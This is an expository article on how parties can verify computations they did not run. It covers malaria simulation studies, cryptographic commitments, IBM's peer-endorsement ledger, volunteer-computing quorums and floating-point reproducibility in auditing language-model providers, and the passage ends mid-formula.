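# Trust, distributed verification and shared oversight of machine learning and simulation systems

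## What different parties need to know about a model they did not run

Governments, companies and courts often act on the output of computer models that someone else built and ran. Some are simulations, which follow explicit rules for how a disease, a climate or a market behaves. Others are machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. The people who act on the output usually cannot repeat the computation, and they may have no right to inspect it. Distributed verification methods split the checking among several parties, so that none has to redo all the work or take all of it on faith. The prover is the party that ran the model and makes a claim about it. A verifier checks that claim, usually with less computing power or less access than the prover.

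A health ministry fighting malaria may have to choose between insecticide-treated bed nets and indoor spraying, which coats the inside walls of houses with insecticide. In its malaria guidelines, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) conditionally recommends against using both in the same area and asks countries to deliver one of them well. To compare the two, the ministry turns to OpenMalaria, an open-source simulator that tracks each person's infections in an artificial population, but other people run the simulations. Raman, Vaculin and colleagues (2018) use this scenario in *Trusted Multi-Party Computation and Verifiable Simulations* and give two reasons to worry about those people. One of them may manufacture nets and report numbers that favour nets, and another may be short of computing power and make mistakes. Bore, Raman and colleagues (2018) note in *Promoting Distributed Trust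 in Machine Learning and Computational Simulation* that ministries would still rather rely on other people's results, because running the models again may cost too much.

*Modeling the Cost Effectiveness of Malaria Control Interventions* (Stuckey, Stevenson and colleagues, 2014) compares bed nets and spraying in a district in western Kenya. In a simulated population of 100,000 over five years, nets alone, with 56% of people sleeping under them, averted about 70,900 disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to illness and early death). Spraying alone, at 70% coverage, averted about 30,300. The two together averted about 71,500, so on these figures a district that already has nets gains almost nothing from spraying. The team ran its simulations through malariacontrol.net, a project that used computer time donated by members of the public. Before asking a health ministry to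 trust their findings, the modellers therefore had to decide whether they could trust results from strangers' computers.

### Four claims that can fail separately

An official using figures from a malaria model that someone else ran might want to check four things. The first is computational integrity, the computer science term for whether the stated program ran on the stated inputs and gave the reported output. The second is provenance, or whether the data and the model came from where people say they did. The third is fitness for the decision, or whether the model represents malaria in the district well enough to choose between nets and spraying. The fourth is whether the model, together with the people and software around it, behaves acceptably once the ministry relies on it.

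Even if every volunteer's computer in the Kenyan study ran OpenMalaria faithfully, the comparison between nets and spraying would still depend on the model's settings. Stuckey and colleagues report that their settings gave spraying half the killing and deterrent effect of nets. In the version they used, spraying acted only on mosquitoes resting indoors after a blood meal, while nets also killed mosquitoes before the meal. The team wrote that the spraying settings needed an update from field experiments. A perfect rerun would use the same settings and reproduce the 30,300. Better settings might well leave nets ahead, but rerunning the model with the old ones can't show whether they would. The problem is easy to miss because the model's results for nets and spraying together fell within the range that researchers observed in the field. That agreement is only weak evidence of how much each method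 contributes, which is what the ministry needs to know.

Something similar may have happened in Tanzania, where the national malaria programme used OpenMalaria to revise its strategy in 2018. *Sub-national tailoring of malaria interventions in Mainland Tanzania* (Runge, Thawer and colleagues, 2022) assumed that half of all nets would still be in use after three years. It also modelled a short-lived version of one spray, which the paper says probably understates what spraying can do. *Heterogeneity of use, access, and retention of insecticide-treated nets* (Glover, Koenker and colleagues, 2026) has since estimated that people in six other African countries used their nets for 21 months on average, with regional averages from 12 to 38 months. If Tanzanian households are similar, both assumptions bias the comparison towards nets, without anyone having to cheat. The Tanzanian team also assumed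 strong insecticide resistance in mosquitoes everywhere, which biases the comparison the other way by an unknown amount.

Data may not come from the claimed source even when the computation is correct. *Simulating the council-specific impact of anti-malaria interventions* (Runge, Snow and colleagues, 2020) fitted OpenMalaria to all 184 councils, or local districts, of mainland Tanzania. It used school and household surveys, the census, mosquito surveillance, the national programme's records of net deliveries and estimates from the Malaria Atlas Project. If a net manufacturer passed off its own durability figures as data from one of those surveys, every later step could still run as stated. Conversely, the program and data can be genuine while some results are invented. A worker might run out of computing time after completing one of the five planned random repetitions and make up the other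 four.

Conduct in use is the hardest of the four to establish, because it depends on what people do with a model after everyone has approved it. In *How can modeling responsibly inform decision-making in malaria?*, Gerardin and Penny (2025) think that a model with good local input can usefully compare interventions in relative terms, but that its outputs are not accurate enough to choose between combinations of interventions unless the difference is large and holds despite uncertainty about local conditions. A ministry could take a model that is fit for rough ranking and feed its outputs to an optimiser that searches for the plan that meets an exact health target, a use they call inappropriate. Or it could quote only the runs that support a plan it has already chosen. In both cases, the ministry would be misusing a sound model and genuine runs. A good outcome also does not show that the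 computation was sound, because a run doctored to favour nets does no visible harm in a district where nets were the better choice anyway.

Writers on this subject use "verification" and "validation" in different ways. In engineering, "verification" means checking whether a program correctly carries out its design and equations, and "validation" means checking whether the model matches the real world well enough for its purpose. Raman and colleagues, who designed a blockchain (a shared ledger that parties can add to but not rewrite) for recording simulations, use "validation" for peers recomputing individual steps and "verification" for a later check of the whole recorded process. Bore and colleagues use "validation" in both senses within one paper. Here, "verification" means checking a prover's claim, and "fitness for the decision" means what engineers call validation.

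### Why no party can inspect everything

The most obvious way to check a model is to run it again. For malaria models, this takes a lot of computing but is feasible. The Tanzanian calibration took 23,940 simulated scenarios. The paper *malariasimple* gives average run times for a different malaria simulator of about one minute for a small population with low transmission and nine minutes for a large population with high transmission. At that pace, 23,940 runs in a row would take between 16 days and five months. A research institute with many machines could finish much sooner, but a ministry without the machines or staff could not. Large neural networks are harder to check. Raman and colleagues point out that the simplest way to check a trained network is to train it again, often on specialised hardware.

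Some simulation studies are too large for a reviewer to rerun, and they produce too many output files to read. *What Should Vaccine Developers Ask?*, an earlier OpenMalaria paper, is based on more than 32,000 runs, which followed several thousand others used to fit the model to 61 sets of field conditions. According to *Simulation of malaria epidemiology and control in the highlands of western Kenya*, the volunteer network could handle experiments of up to 100,000 scenarios.

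Anyone can read OpenMalaria's code, but some owners will not show their material. A company that sells access to a learned model normally treats the model's internal parameters as a trade secret, and a net manufacturer may treat its product tests the same way. A holder of patient records may have no right to share them, even if willing. Raman and colleagues describe a case with private data on both sides. One party trains a network on data that it will not release, and the peers who are supposed to check the training hold private datasets that are too small to train a network from scratch.

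Even with full access to a model, no single person knows enough to judge it. The Kenyan comparison, for example, requires knowledge of mosquito behaviour, the simulator's C++ code and the cost of delivering a net. Modellers and decision-makers also each assume that the other has checked the model. Gerardin and Penny report that several modelling groups now apply malaria models as black boxes that they do not fully understand, and that decision-makers seldom ask for proof of rigour because they trust the modellers to have tested the models.

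### Hashes, trees, commitments and signatures

Most schemes for sharing the work of checking use the same few cryptographic tools. These tools are used to check whether two sets of data are identical and who vouched for them, but they cannot show that the data are true.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, typically 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing the net coverage in an OpenMalaria input file from 56% to 80% gives a new hash that looks unrelated to the old one. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash, so two parties can confirm that they hold identical files by comparing a few dozen characters. malariacontrol.net used hashes in this way. *BOINC II*, a set of slides by Maire and Søttrup on the project's software, lists a checksum (a hash that identifies a file) among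 the details in the database for each version of the program.

A Merkle tree extends this to a large collection. The prover hashes each of the 23,940 output files, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until a single hash, the root, remains. If the ministry asks for run number 7,000, the prover sends that file and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, a total of 15 hashes of 256 bits each, or 480 bytes. The ministry uses them to recompute the root. If the result matches the prover's root, the file was in the collection when the prover computed that root, and the ministry can confirm this without downloading the other 23,939 files.

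A commitment is a short published value, such as a Merkle root, that prevents the prover from changing a piece of data later without someone noticing. If the data must stay secret for a while, the prover adds a long random number to the file before hashing it. Without that number, the secret may be easy to guess. For example, a coverage figure in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. To open the commitment, the prover reveals the file and the random number. The order of events matters more than the mathematics, because a prover who commits before learning which runs the verifier will examine cannot repair those runs afterwards without being noticed.

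A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a private key. The signer combines this secret key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone can use the matching public key to check whether the signature belongs to that file. The malariacontrol.net page *Read our rules and policies* stated to volunteers that the project signed all its program files on a secure computer with no internet connection. An attacker who broke into the download server could therefore replace a program but could not sign the replacement. Signatures are unreliable if someone else obtains the private key, and they do not show that a program is free of mistakes.

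### Checking a random sample

With a commitment in place, a verifier can recompute a few runs and learn a good deal about the rest. Let σ be the fraction of runs that are wrong and k the number that the verifier picks at random. Each check misses the problem with probability 1 − σ, and all k checks miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. The chance of catching at least one bad run is therefore

1 − (1 − σ)^k

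If 10% of the runs are wrong and the ministry checks 30 at random, its chance of finding at least one wrong run is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. The formula doesn't include the total number of runs, so 30 checks work about as well for 30 million runs as for 3,000. At one to nine minutes a run, the checks would take between half an hour and four and a half hours.

Checking a sample of runs works much less well when errors are rare. If 1% of the runs are wrong, 30 checks have only a 26% chance of catching one, and reaching 95% takes about 300 checks. If a single run out of 23,940 is wrong, 30 checks have about one chance in 800 of finding it. The effect of a missed error depends on how the runs combine. The Kenyan study averaged 70 runs for each combination of interventions, so to shift an average, a cheat would have to change many runs slightly or a few drastically, and drastic changes stand out.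 In neural network training, each step starts from the result of the one before, so one falsified step corrupts everything after it, even though the later steps all pass inspection.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier will recognise a bad run when they recompute it. Two honest runs may not match exactly if the simulation uses random numbers or the computers round differently.

### Whom one must still trust

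Every check depends on a trust assumption, something that must be true of people, hardware or mathematics for the check to be valid. Checking whether a model is fit for the decision always depends on people, since expert reviewers must be competent and free to disagree. Checks of computational integrity can rely on a wider choice of assumptions, ranging roughly from those that require the most of the participants to those that require the least.

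The most demanding common assumption is an honest majority. Several parties compute the same thing and accept the answer with the most votes, which is right as long as more than half of the voters are honest and competent. Raman and colleagues make the stronger assumption that all the peers who recompute the work are honest. Voting works badly when one person can cast several votes. malariacontrol.net required little more than a working email address from its volunteers, so one person could easily have registered several times.

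It is easier to believe that at least one party is honest. Maire and Søttrup describe how malariacontrol.net required two results for each task, from different users, and compared them bit for bit. If either volunteer is honest, a false result from the other will not match. The project then knows that something is wrong, but not which result to discard. One honest party is enough only if there is a procedure that lets that party prove it is right, however many others disagree.

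A verifier can instead rely on an honest hardware maker. Some chips can sign a statement about which software they are running, which is called attestation. The ministry then doesn't need to trust the computer's owner, even if the owner sells nets, but it does need to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip without exploitable flaws and kept its signing keys safe. In one respect this is a stronger assumption than one honest party among many, because no other party can take the manufacturer's place.

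The methods at the far end need only mathematical assumptions. The prover supplies a cryptographic proof that the program gave the stated output, and the verifier can accept the proof even if the prover is a known liar. This is secure as long as the verifier's checking software is correct and certain problems, such as finding two files with the same hash, are too hard for anyone to solve. Assumptions about hardness have a good but imperfect record. In 2004, a team led by the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang published pairs of different messages with the same hash under MD5, the function used for the checksums in malariacontrol.net's database.

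## Recomputing a simulation among peers and logging it on a shared ledger

Checking a random sample can miss a single bad step that spoils all the later ones. In 2018, researchers at IBM proposed that peers should recompute every step instead and record the approved results on a shared ledger. Raman and colleagues worked out the mathematics and tried the idea on a small neural network. Bore and colleagues, many of them the same people, built a prototype around OpenMalaria.

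### From the client to the ledger

The design applies to any computation that proceeds in steps. After t steps, the computation has a state X(t), a list of numbers that holds everything the next step needs. In a malaria simulation, the state might record the infections of each simulated person. In neural network training, it is the network's internal parameters. A rule f turns each state into the next:

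X(t+1) = f(X(t), θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for randomness from outside, such as the draws that decide which mosquito bites infect someone.

The prover, whom Raman and colleagues call the client, runs the computation and groups the states into frames. Each frame starts with one full state, called a checkpoint, and then lists only the change from each state to the next. Changes are usually small, so they take fewer bits to send than full states. The client also rounds them to save more space, and ε is the largest error this rounding may introduce. If a change is too large to encode this way, the client starts again from a new checkpoint.

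The client sends each frame to several endorsers, peers who know the rule f. An endorser applies f to one reported state and compares the result with the next state the client reported. The step passes if the two differ by no more than a tolerance Δ, and the frame passes if all its steps pass. Because the client reports the intermediate states, endorsers can start checking from any of them. One group can check steps 1 to 100 while another checks steps 101 to 200, so a simulation that took weeks to run may take much less time to check, although checking it takes at least as much computing in total.

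Other peers, called orderers, collect the approvals and append a frame to the ledger once all the earlier frames are there. Bore and colleagues used Hyperledger Fabric, open-source software for permissioned ledgers, which only identified members can join. Each block of entries contains a hash of the block before it. Anyone who alters an old entry therefore changes every later hash, and members who hold their own copies can see the mismatch. Ledgers normally require all peers to get exactly the same result from a computation, but honest peers often get different results with decimal arithmetic, so the IBM researchers allowed a tolerance.

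### What the tolerance catches

How large an error can slip past an endorser depends on how strongly f reacts to small changes in the state. Raman and colleagues assume that f is L-Lipschitz, which means that if two states are some distance apart, one step leaves them at most L times that distance apart:

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖

The bars denote the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers.

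Take an honest client whose exact states are X(t) and X(t+1), and call the rounded versions that it reports R(t) and R(t+1). Each lies within ε of the exact state. The endorser sees only the rounded versions, so it computes f(R(t)), which can differ from the exact X(t+1) by up to Lε. The reported R(t+1) can differ from X(t+1) by another ε. Adding the two gives

‖f(R(t)) − R(t+1)‖ ≤ Lε + ε = (L + 1)ε

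An honest step therefore always passes if ε ≤ Δ/(L + 1). An endorser is also certain to reject any reported state that is more than Δ + Lε from the correct one, because the endorser's own result is within Lε of the correct state and so must be more than Δ from the reported state.

With L = 1.5 and Δ = 0.05, the client may round by up to 0.05/2.5 = 0.02. Endorsers then never flag an error below 0.02 and always flag one above 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.08. An error between 0.02 and 0.08 may pass or fail, depending on whether it adds to the rounding errors or cancels them. Finer rounding narrows this range towards the tolerance Δ, but the client must send more data.

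In practice, L may be unknown in advance. If the client guesses too low, it rounds too coarsely and honest work fails verification. Raman and colleagues suggest that after a rejection the client should either check its computation or resend the same state with more digits, whichever uses fewer resources.

Both guarantees hold for one step at a time, and they assume that the previous reported state was within ε of the correct one. Each endorser starts from the last reported state, so a dishonest client can add an error of 0.05 in the same direction at every step and pass every check. If f neither magnifies nor shrinks differences, the reported state is off by 50 after 1,000 steps. If f magnifies every difference by 1.5, it is off by about 5.7 after only ten steps, more than 100 times the tolerance. Errors build up less in a process that settles back after a disturbance. If f halves every difference,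 the total error never exceeds 0.1. The tolerance is therefore a poor guide to how wrong the final answer can be, and the ministry would need to know how errors build up in the particular model.

To save space, the orderers store only one state in every K. An auditor of the ledger recomputes K steps at a time and compares the result with the stored state, using a looser tolerance than the endorsers use. Raman and colleagues describe the endorsers' check as stricter but print the inequality as Δ_val ≥ Δ_ver, where Δ_val is the endorsers' tolerance and Δ_ver the auditor's. A stricter check has a smaller tolerance, so the inequality should be reversed. Their suggested spacing, K = Δ_ver/Δ_val, also makes sense only if Δ_ver is the larger tolerance.

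An honest record can differ from the auditor's recomputation by as much as (L^K + 1)Kε. In the example above, that is 0.86 if the ledger keeps every fifth state and 11.7 if it keeps every tenth. To avoid accusing honest clients, an auditor has to allow for differences this large, so when L is above 1 the audit is much weaker than the original check. For the same reason, the simple ratio for K is safe only when K is 1 or L is no greater than 1.

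### Checking runs that differ by chance

The analysis so far assumes that the endorsers can use the same random draws as the client. Sometimes they can't, because the simulator hides its draws or because the randomness comes from private training data. In that case, Raman and colleagues have m endorsers each run the step with their own draws, average the results, and accept the client's state if it is close enough to the average. Without shared draws, the endorsers can tell whether the client's result looks typical, but not whether the client ran the step correctly.

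Adding endorsers has a limited benefit. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of s, the gap between the client's run and the average of m others has a standard deviation of s√(1 + 1/m), which is 1.41s for one endorser and 1.10s for five. With unlimited endorsers it would still be s, because the client's own run varies. The tolerance has to be wide enough for this variation, and a client can hide a false result within it.

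The rule also rejects honest but unusual results. Raman and colleagues present the removal of outliers as a benefit, and it may be one in neural network training, but in epidemiology the outliers can matter. In a small village, for example, malaria might die out in half of the simulated runs and infect 20% of people in the other half. The average would be 10%, and every honest run would be ten percentage points away from it. An average is also easier to manipulate than a median. One dishonest endorser out of five can shift the average by 0.05 by reporting a result that is off by 0.25.

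### The neural network experiment

Raman and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The client trained a network with one hidden layer of 25 units for 1,000 iterations, with ten images per iteration. Five endorsers checked each state by comparing it with the average of their own recomputations. The researchers tightened the tolerance as training went on, since the network's parameters should change less near the end.

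They varied the tolerance, the coarseness of the rounding and the maximum length of a frame. Stricter tolerances led to many more recomputations. Coarse rounding reduced the amount of data sent but made honest steps fail more often. Longer frames also saved data, but the client had more steps to redo after a rejection, because it had to redo every later step in the frame.

Under the strictest tolerance, the network was almost as precise as one trained on batches of 50 images. Raman and colleagues attribute the gain to the endorsers, who rejected updates that strayed from their average. Five endorsers with ten images each amount to a batch of 50, so the client was in effect using their computing power and data. That could help a client with a slow machine. The experiment provides little evidence about catching cheats, because nobody in it cheated and the results concern overhead and precision.

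### The malaria experiment

Bore and colleagues did include faulty workers. They ran 144 copies of OpenMalaria on IBM's cloud, and each performed eight simulations, giving 1,152 results. They treated each result as a separate source and made a random 10% faulty. A client then requested scores for 500 policies, each combining bed-net and spraying coverage. The score combined disability-adjusted life years with the policy's cost.

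The faulty sources added random noise to the true score. In one version the noise was unbiased. In the others it favoured policies with more nets than spraying, to mimic a worker with an interest in selling nets. A constant c set the strength of this bias. The bias was crude at c = 10, where a policy with full net coverage and no spraying gained ten standard deviations on average.

After each check, everyone who had produced or endorsed the result received the same mark. Over many checks, each source built up a record of how often its groups failed and how far their results disagreed. Bore and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the records of honest and faulty sources. The statistic is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

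With strong bias (c = 10), the failure records separated biased sources from honest ones with a KS statistic of 0.344 (p = 1.9 × 10^-11). The sizes of the disagreements separated them slightly better, at 0.407. For sources that were merely noisy, the KS statistic for failures was 0.11 (p = 0.13), so the test could not distinguish them from honest ones. Missing noisy sources matters less than it seems, because unbiased noise largely cancels when a study averages many runs, while a bias towards nets doesn't.

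Identifying individual culprits was harder. Bore and colleagues used a classifier that compares each source with those whose records look most similar. A weak bias (c = 2) raised false alarms and barely improved detection. The classifier did much better at c = 5, but when the bias grew to 10 or 15, both false alarms and missed culprits increased. Heavily biased sources caused so many failures that the honest sources grouped with them also looked faulty.

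Much of this is due to the shared marks. If 10% of sources are faulty and a group has six members, the chance that an honest source's five companions are all honest is 0.9^5, or 59%, so it shares about 41% of its checks with at least one faulty source. False alarms are also harmful when most sources are honest. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the faulty sources and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones, which is about the highest false-alarm rate on the published plot. If nine out of ten sources are honest, half of those flagged would be honest. A project could use such a score to decide whose work to check again, but it would be a poor basis for expelling anyone.

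### Costs and assumptions

With E endorsers for each frame, the network does (1 + E) times as much computing as the client would alone, plus the work of compressing and storing the states. With five endorsers, the 23,940 runs of the Tanzanian calibration would become 143,640. Doing the runs in parallel shortens the wait, but somebody still has to pay for the machines. The design is therefore poorly suited to a ministry that wanted to avoid the expense of rerunning a model, unless the peers have spare computing power or share the results among many users.

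Sending the states also takes a lot of bandwidth. The MNIST network had fewer than 20,000 parameters, so a full state at 32 bits per parameter is about 80 kilobytes. For a network with 100 billion parameters, one state would be 400 gigabytes, and the client has to report the change at every training step. Compression helps, but the size of each report still grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

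The analysis also assumes that the endorsers are honest. Raman, Varshney and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in IBM's patent for the design, *Distributed platform for computation and trusted validation*, that endorsers "can be erroneous, adversarial, or slow to compute". Even without colluding, an endorser can approve the client's answer without recomputing it, because it receives the answer before doing any work. Its approval would look the same on the ledger as one backed by recomputation, and nobody will notice as long as the client is honest. One remedy is to slip in a few deliberately wrong frames and see which endorsers approve them.

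The OpenMalaria experiment is a more realistic test than the theory because faulty sources could serve as endorsers. But the prototype relied on what Bore and colleagues call a trusted service to validate the workers' output, and its ledger had only three nodes, a number chosen for the experiment. An organisation that runs all of a ledger's nodes can replace every copy at once, and the chain of hashes does not prevent this. A ministry that distrusts a net manufacturer benefits from the ledger only if the manufacturer's rivals, or the ministry itself, run some of the nodes.

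The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for many simulations. Raman and colleagues argue that most physical systems are smooth and that small changes in malaria policy should lead to small changes in outcomes. Anderson (2019) claims nearly the opposite, that "physical simulations are typically not stable," in *BOINC*, which describes the software behind malariacontrol.net and many other volunteer projects. The two claims are partly about different things, because in a chaotic system, such as a weather model, a single step can be smooth while small differences still grow exponentially over many steps. An endorser who checks one step at a time can handle this growth, but an auditor who has to recompute many steps in a row cannot. In models of individual people, even a single step may not be smooth. A person either catches malaria or doesn't, so a tiny difference in a number near the threshold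 can change the outcome, and then no reasonable value of L describes that step.

### Quorums in volunteer computing

Volunteer computing projects had used a simpler method to check strangers' work for years before IBM's proposal. BOINC sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. If they don't, it sends the job to a third computer, and so on until it has the required number of matching results, called the quorum, or the job reaches a limit on attempts. malariacontrol.net used a quorum of two. According to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), that project, which looks for pulsars in telescope data, required three matching results in its first year and two after that, always from different volunteers. By then, its search of one dataset had produced about 176 million results.

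Projects can also set tolerances. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, accepted two results if their frequencies agreed to within 0.1 hertz and quantities such as signal power to within 1%. *SETI@home* (2025) reports that the method worked well but at first halved the project's effective computing power. The project then exempted computers that had returned several correct results in a row, but still checked some of their work at random. A computer that failed a check had to earn its exemption again. This cut the overhead to a few percent, compared with the 500% that five endorsers add in IBM's design.

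The saving carries a risk, because a cheat can behave well until the checks become rare. If the project checks 5% of a trusted computer's jobs, someone who falsifies 60 of them has about a 5% chance of escaping every check, but may do considerable damage before being caught. Anderson maintains that the error rate stays low even with malicious volunteers. That may be enough for an astronomical search that follows up its best candidates with new observations. A health ministry has no equivalent follow-up and might prefer more checking.

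Quorums are safer than IBM's endorsements in one respect. Neither computer receives the other's answer, so a volunteer can't get credit by copying. But if a job nearly always has the same answer, such as testing whether a large number is prime, a volunteer can return "not prime" every time without doing the work and usually match. Anderson's solution is to make the program also report a value that depends on its intermediate calculations, which a volunteer can't guess. IBM's endorsers could do something similar by committing to their own results before they see the client's.

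A quorum fails when its members make the same mistake. Roberts warned about this in *No consensus yet => random result*, a discussion on the Einstein@Home forum, when a volunteer was releasing modified versions of the project's program. If a modified version gave wrong results, two of the three computers in a quorum might be running it and outvote the correct one. IBM's endorsers would be just as vulnerable if they all used the same faulty copy of f. Quorums are also hard to use with random simulations. Moretti (2012) explained in *Higher quorum*, a forum discussion about the protein-modelling program Rosetta, that the same job gives slightly different results each time, so there is no single correct answer to match.

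IBM's design mainly adds a record that outsiders can check. In volunteer computing, the scientists who run the central server compare the results and decide which to accept, and Einstein@Home treats its own servers as the only reliable part of the system. This lets the scientists check the volunteers' work, but an outside body such as a ministry has no way to check the scientists. With a ledger maintained by several organisations, the ministry could see who approved each step and recompute any part it doubts. It could also find the first step that went wrong, whereas a quorum that compares final results shows only that they disagree.

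### What became of the idea

The IBM system seems to have remained a research prototype. Raman, Vaculín and colleagues (2019) published the design at a blockchain conference as *A Scalable Blockchain Approach for Trusted Computation and Verifiable Simulation*, and Remy (2019), one of the designers, presented it in a talk alongside other research on sharing data, models and computing power. In August 2019, IBM sponsored a malaria-control competition on Zindi, a platform for data science contests. Under the rules, IBM was to score every entry itself with a single algorithm. There appears to be no public record of a health ministry or malaria programme relying on the ledger, and malariacontrol.net, the volunteer network it could have served, had closed in 2016.

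Later ledgers for scientific computing have mostly kept the shared record and dropped the recomputation. In *SciChain*, Al-Mamun and Zhao (2020) built a prototype for supercomputers to stop people from falsifying the records of where data came from. They report far lower overhead than other ledger systems and say that SciChain guarantees trustworthy data. A ledger can guarantee something narrower, that nobody has changed an entry since it was made. If a worker invents the results of four of five repetitions and registers the files, their hashes will match at every later check.

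A record of origins can still help when someone discovers a mistake. Marchioro, Velegrakis and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Provenance for Big Data Science*, designed a permissioned ledger that gives each dataset or program a permanent identifier and links it to the experiments that used it. If a survey of bed-net durability turned out to be false, researchers could trace which simulations used it, even at other institutions. Recomputing those simulations would not have revealed the problem. The team was still testing a prototype when the paper appeared.

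*A Scientific Data Integrity system based on Blockchain* (Mier Bello, Martínez-Méndez and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype for the Latin American Giant Observatory, a network of cosmic-ray detectors from Mexico to Antarctica. The ledger holds only hashes and descriptions of the data files, which stay where they are, so even very large datasets add little to it. The team states that the system does not prevent anyone from manipulating data and only allows other groups to check whether a file has changed. The software that orders the entries can tolerate nodes that crash, but not nodes that send false information. The prototype assigned three nodes to each of two universities, one in Colombia and one in Ecuador, but ran all six on one eight-core machine. Each university would have to run its own nodes before the record could protect it against the other.

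## Telling honest numerical differences from wrong results

A verifier can check a recomputed file against a hash on a ledger only if the computation is bitwise reproducible, meaning that two honest runs give exactly the same bits. Neural networks and large simulations often are not bitwise reproducible. The verifier then has to decide whether a small difference comes from the hardware or from a prover who took a shortcut.

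### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and a scale. In the 16-bit version, FP16, the largest number is 65,504, and the numbers just below it are 32 apart. The computer rounds after every addition, so floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the order of the additions can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two numbers gives 0, and then adding 1 gives the correct total, 1. If the last two are added first, their exact sum is −65,503, which FP16 cannot store. The computer rounds it to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

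Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and each entry in the result is a long sum of products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits these sums into parts and works on many at once, in an order that depends on the chip and the software. Chips also differ in how many digits they keep while adding. Badash and colleagues multiply the vectors (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), whose exact product is 0.002. They report 0 on Nvidia's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100. This is a little puzzling, because they later find that these two chip generations add products in the same way. Perhaps the software around the multiplication caused the difference.

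Even a single chip can give different results for the same request. A company that serves a language model processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip groups its additions, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model was set always to pick the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). Each token influences the ones after it, so a rounding difference that changes one token can change the rest of the answer.

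Simulations have the same problem when they run on several processors. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026) describes an ocean and sea-ice model that reproduces its results bit for bit on one GPU. On several GPUs, the results agree only to within rounding error, because of how the GPUs combine their partial sums.

### Fixing the order of operations

The most direct remedy is to make every computer add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a software library that does this for the operations in common language models. Matrix multiplication uses three nested loops: over rows, over columns and over the products that make up each entry. Only the order of the third loop affects rounding, so RepOps computes many entries at once but adds the products within each entry one at a time, in a fixed sequence. Chips that follow the same floating-point standard then produce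 identical bits, and the parties can go back to comparing hashes. The paper's procedure for settling disputes between provers depends on this, because it would fail if two honest provers could disagree.

RepOps is slower because it gives up some of the GPU's ability to work in parallel. Arun and colleagues say in their introduction that it adds under 30% to the time for large matrix products, but they later report measurements of about 35% on one GPU and 60–70% on another. A Llama model with one billion parameters took 58% longer to run and 67% longer to train on an A100. On the T4, which has less memory, it took 218% longer to run and 374% longer to train.

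These figures compare RepOps with ordinary software doing the same 32-bit arithmetic on one GPU, the only setup RepOps supports. Chips follow the standard less consistently at 16 bits. Companies often run large models at 16 bits or fewer across many GPUs, so switching to RepOps would add more overhead for them than these figures suggest.

Karvonen and colleagues note that on one type of chip, a provider can remove much of the numerical variation by using routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. The verifier then needs the same type of chip and the same software. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) describe a method that works across different hardware. The prover computes with extra digits, rounds the results and records which way it rounded those near a rounding boundary, so that the verifier can round them the same way. Arun and colleagues cite an overhead of 20–40% for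 this method on GPT-2, an early language model, plus 18 megabytes of rounding records per training step. Over 100,000 steps, the records would total 1.8 terabytes.

### Reproducing the chip's arithmetic

In Hawkeye, the verifier imitates the prover's GPU on an ordinary processor, and the prover's software needs no change. Nvidia has published only part of how its matrix units do arithmetic, so Badash and colleagues worked out the rest by feeding the units chosen numbers. In one test, they had a chip of the A100's generation add 1, −1 and a tiny number. The exact answer is the tiny number, but the chip returns 0 if that number is too small to keep alongside the 1. The smallest nonzero result was 2^−24, which shows how many bits the chip keeps. Other tests showed that the chip cuts off extra bits instead of rounding, and that it adds eight products to the running total before adding the next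 eight. The next generation, Hopper, adds all 16 at once and keeps one more bit.

Badash and colleagues used these findings to write simulators that matched the real chips bit for bit on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. They also report exact matches on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. A verifier using such a simulator needs no tolerance for numerical differences. If a multiplication differs from the simulation by even one bit, the prover did something other than what it described.

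The simulation is very slow. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. A model with eight billion parameters is about the size of 480 such matrices, so checking its main multiplications for 4,096 tokens would take nearly seven hours at this speed. An auditor could run occasional spot checks this way, but could not check much of a company's traffic.

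An auditor also cannot use Hawkeye on a whole model yet. Badash and colleagues leave other operations, such as the attention mechanism of language models, to future work, along with chips from other makers and any link to cryptographic proofs. The auditor has to know which GPU the prover used.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues accept that honest runs will differ and test whether the differences are larger than rounding would produce. Suppose a company sells access to Llama 3.1 8B, a model that anyone can download. The company promises 16-bit weights (the model's internal parameters) but secretly quantizes them to 4 bits each, which makes the model cheaper to run but can make its answers worse. An auditor with a copy of the original model wants to detect the switch from the answers alone.

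To choose the next token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The software then adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines a whole sequence of pseudorandom draws. An auditor who knows the seed can generate the same noise, so that rounding is the only reason left for two honest parties to pick different tokens. The auditor runs the prompt and the company's answer through the original model in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer, and computes a gap for each token:

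gap = (ℓ_a + T·g_a) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

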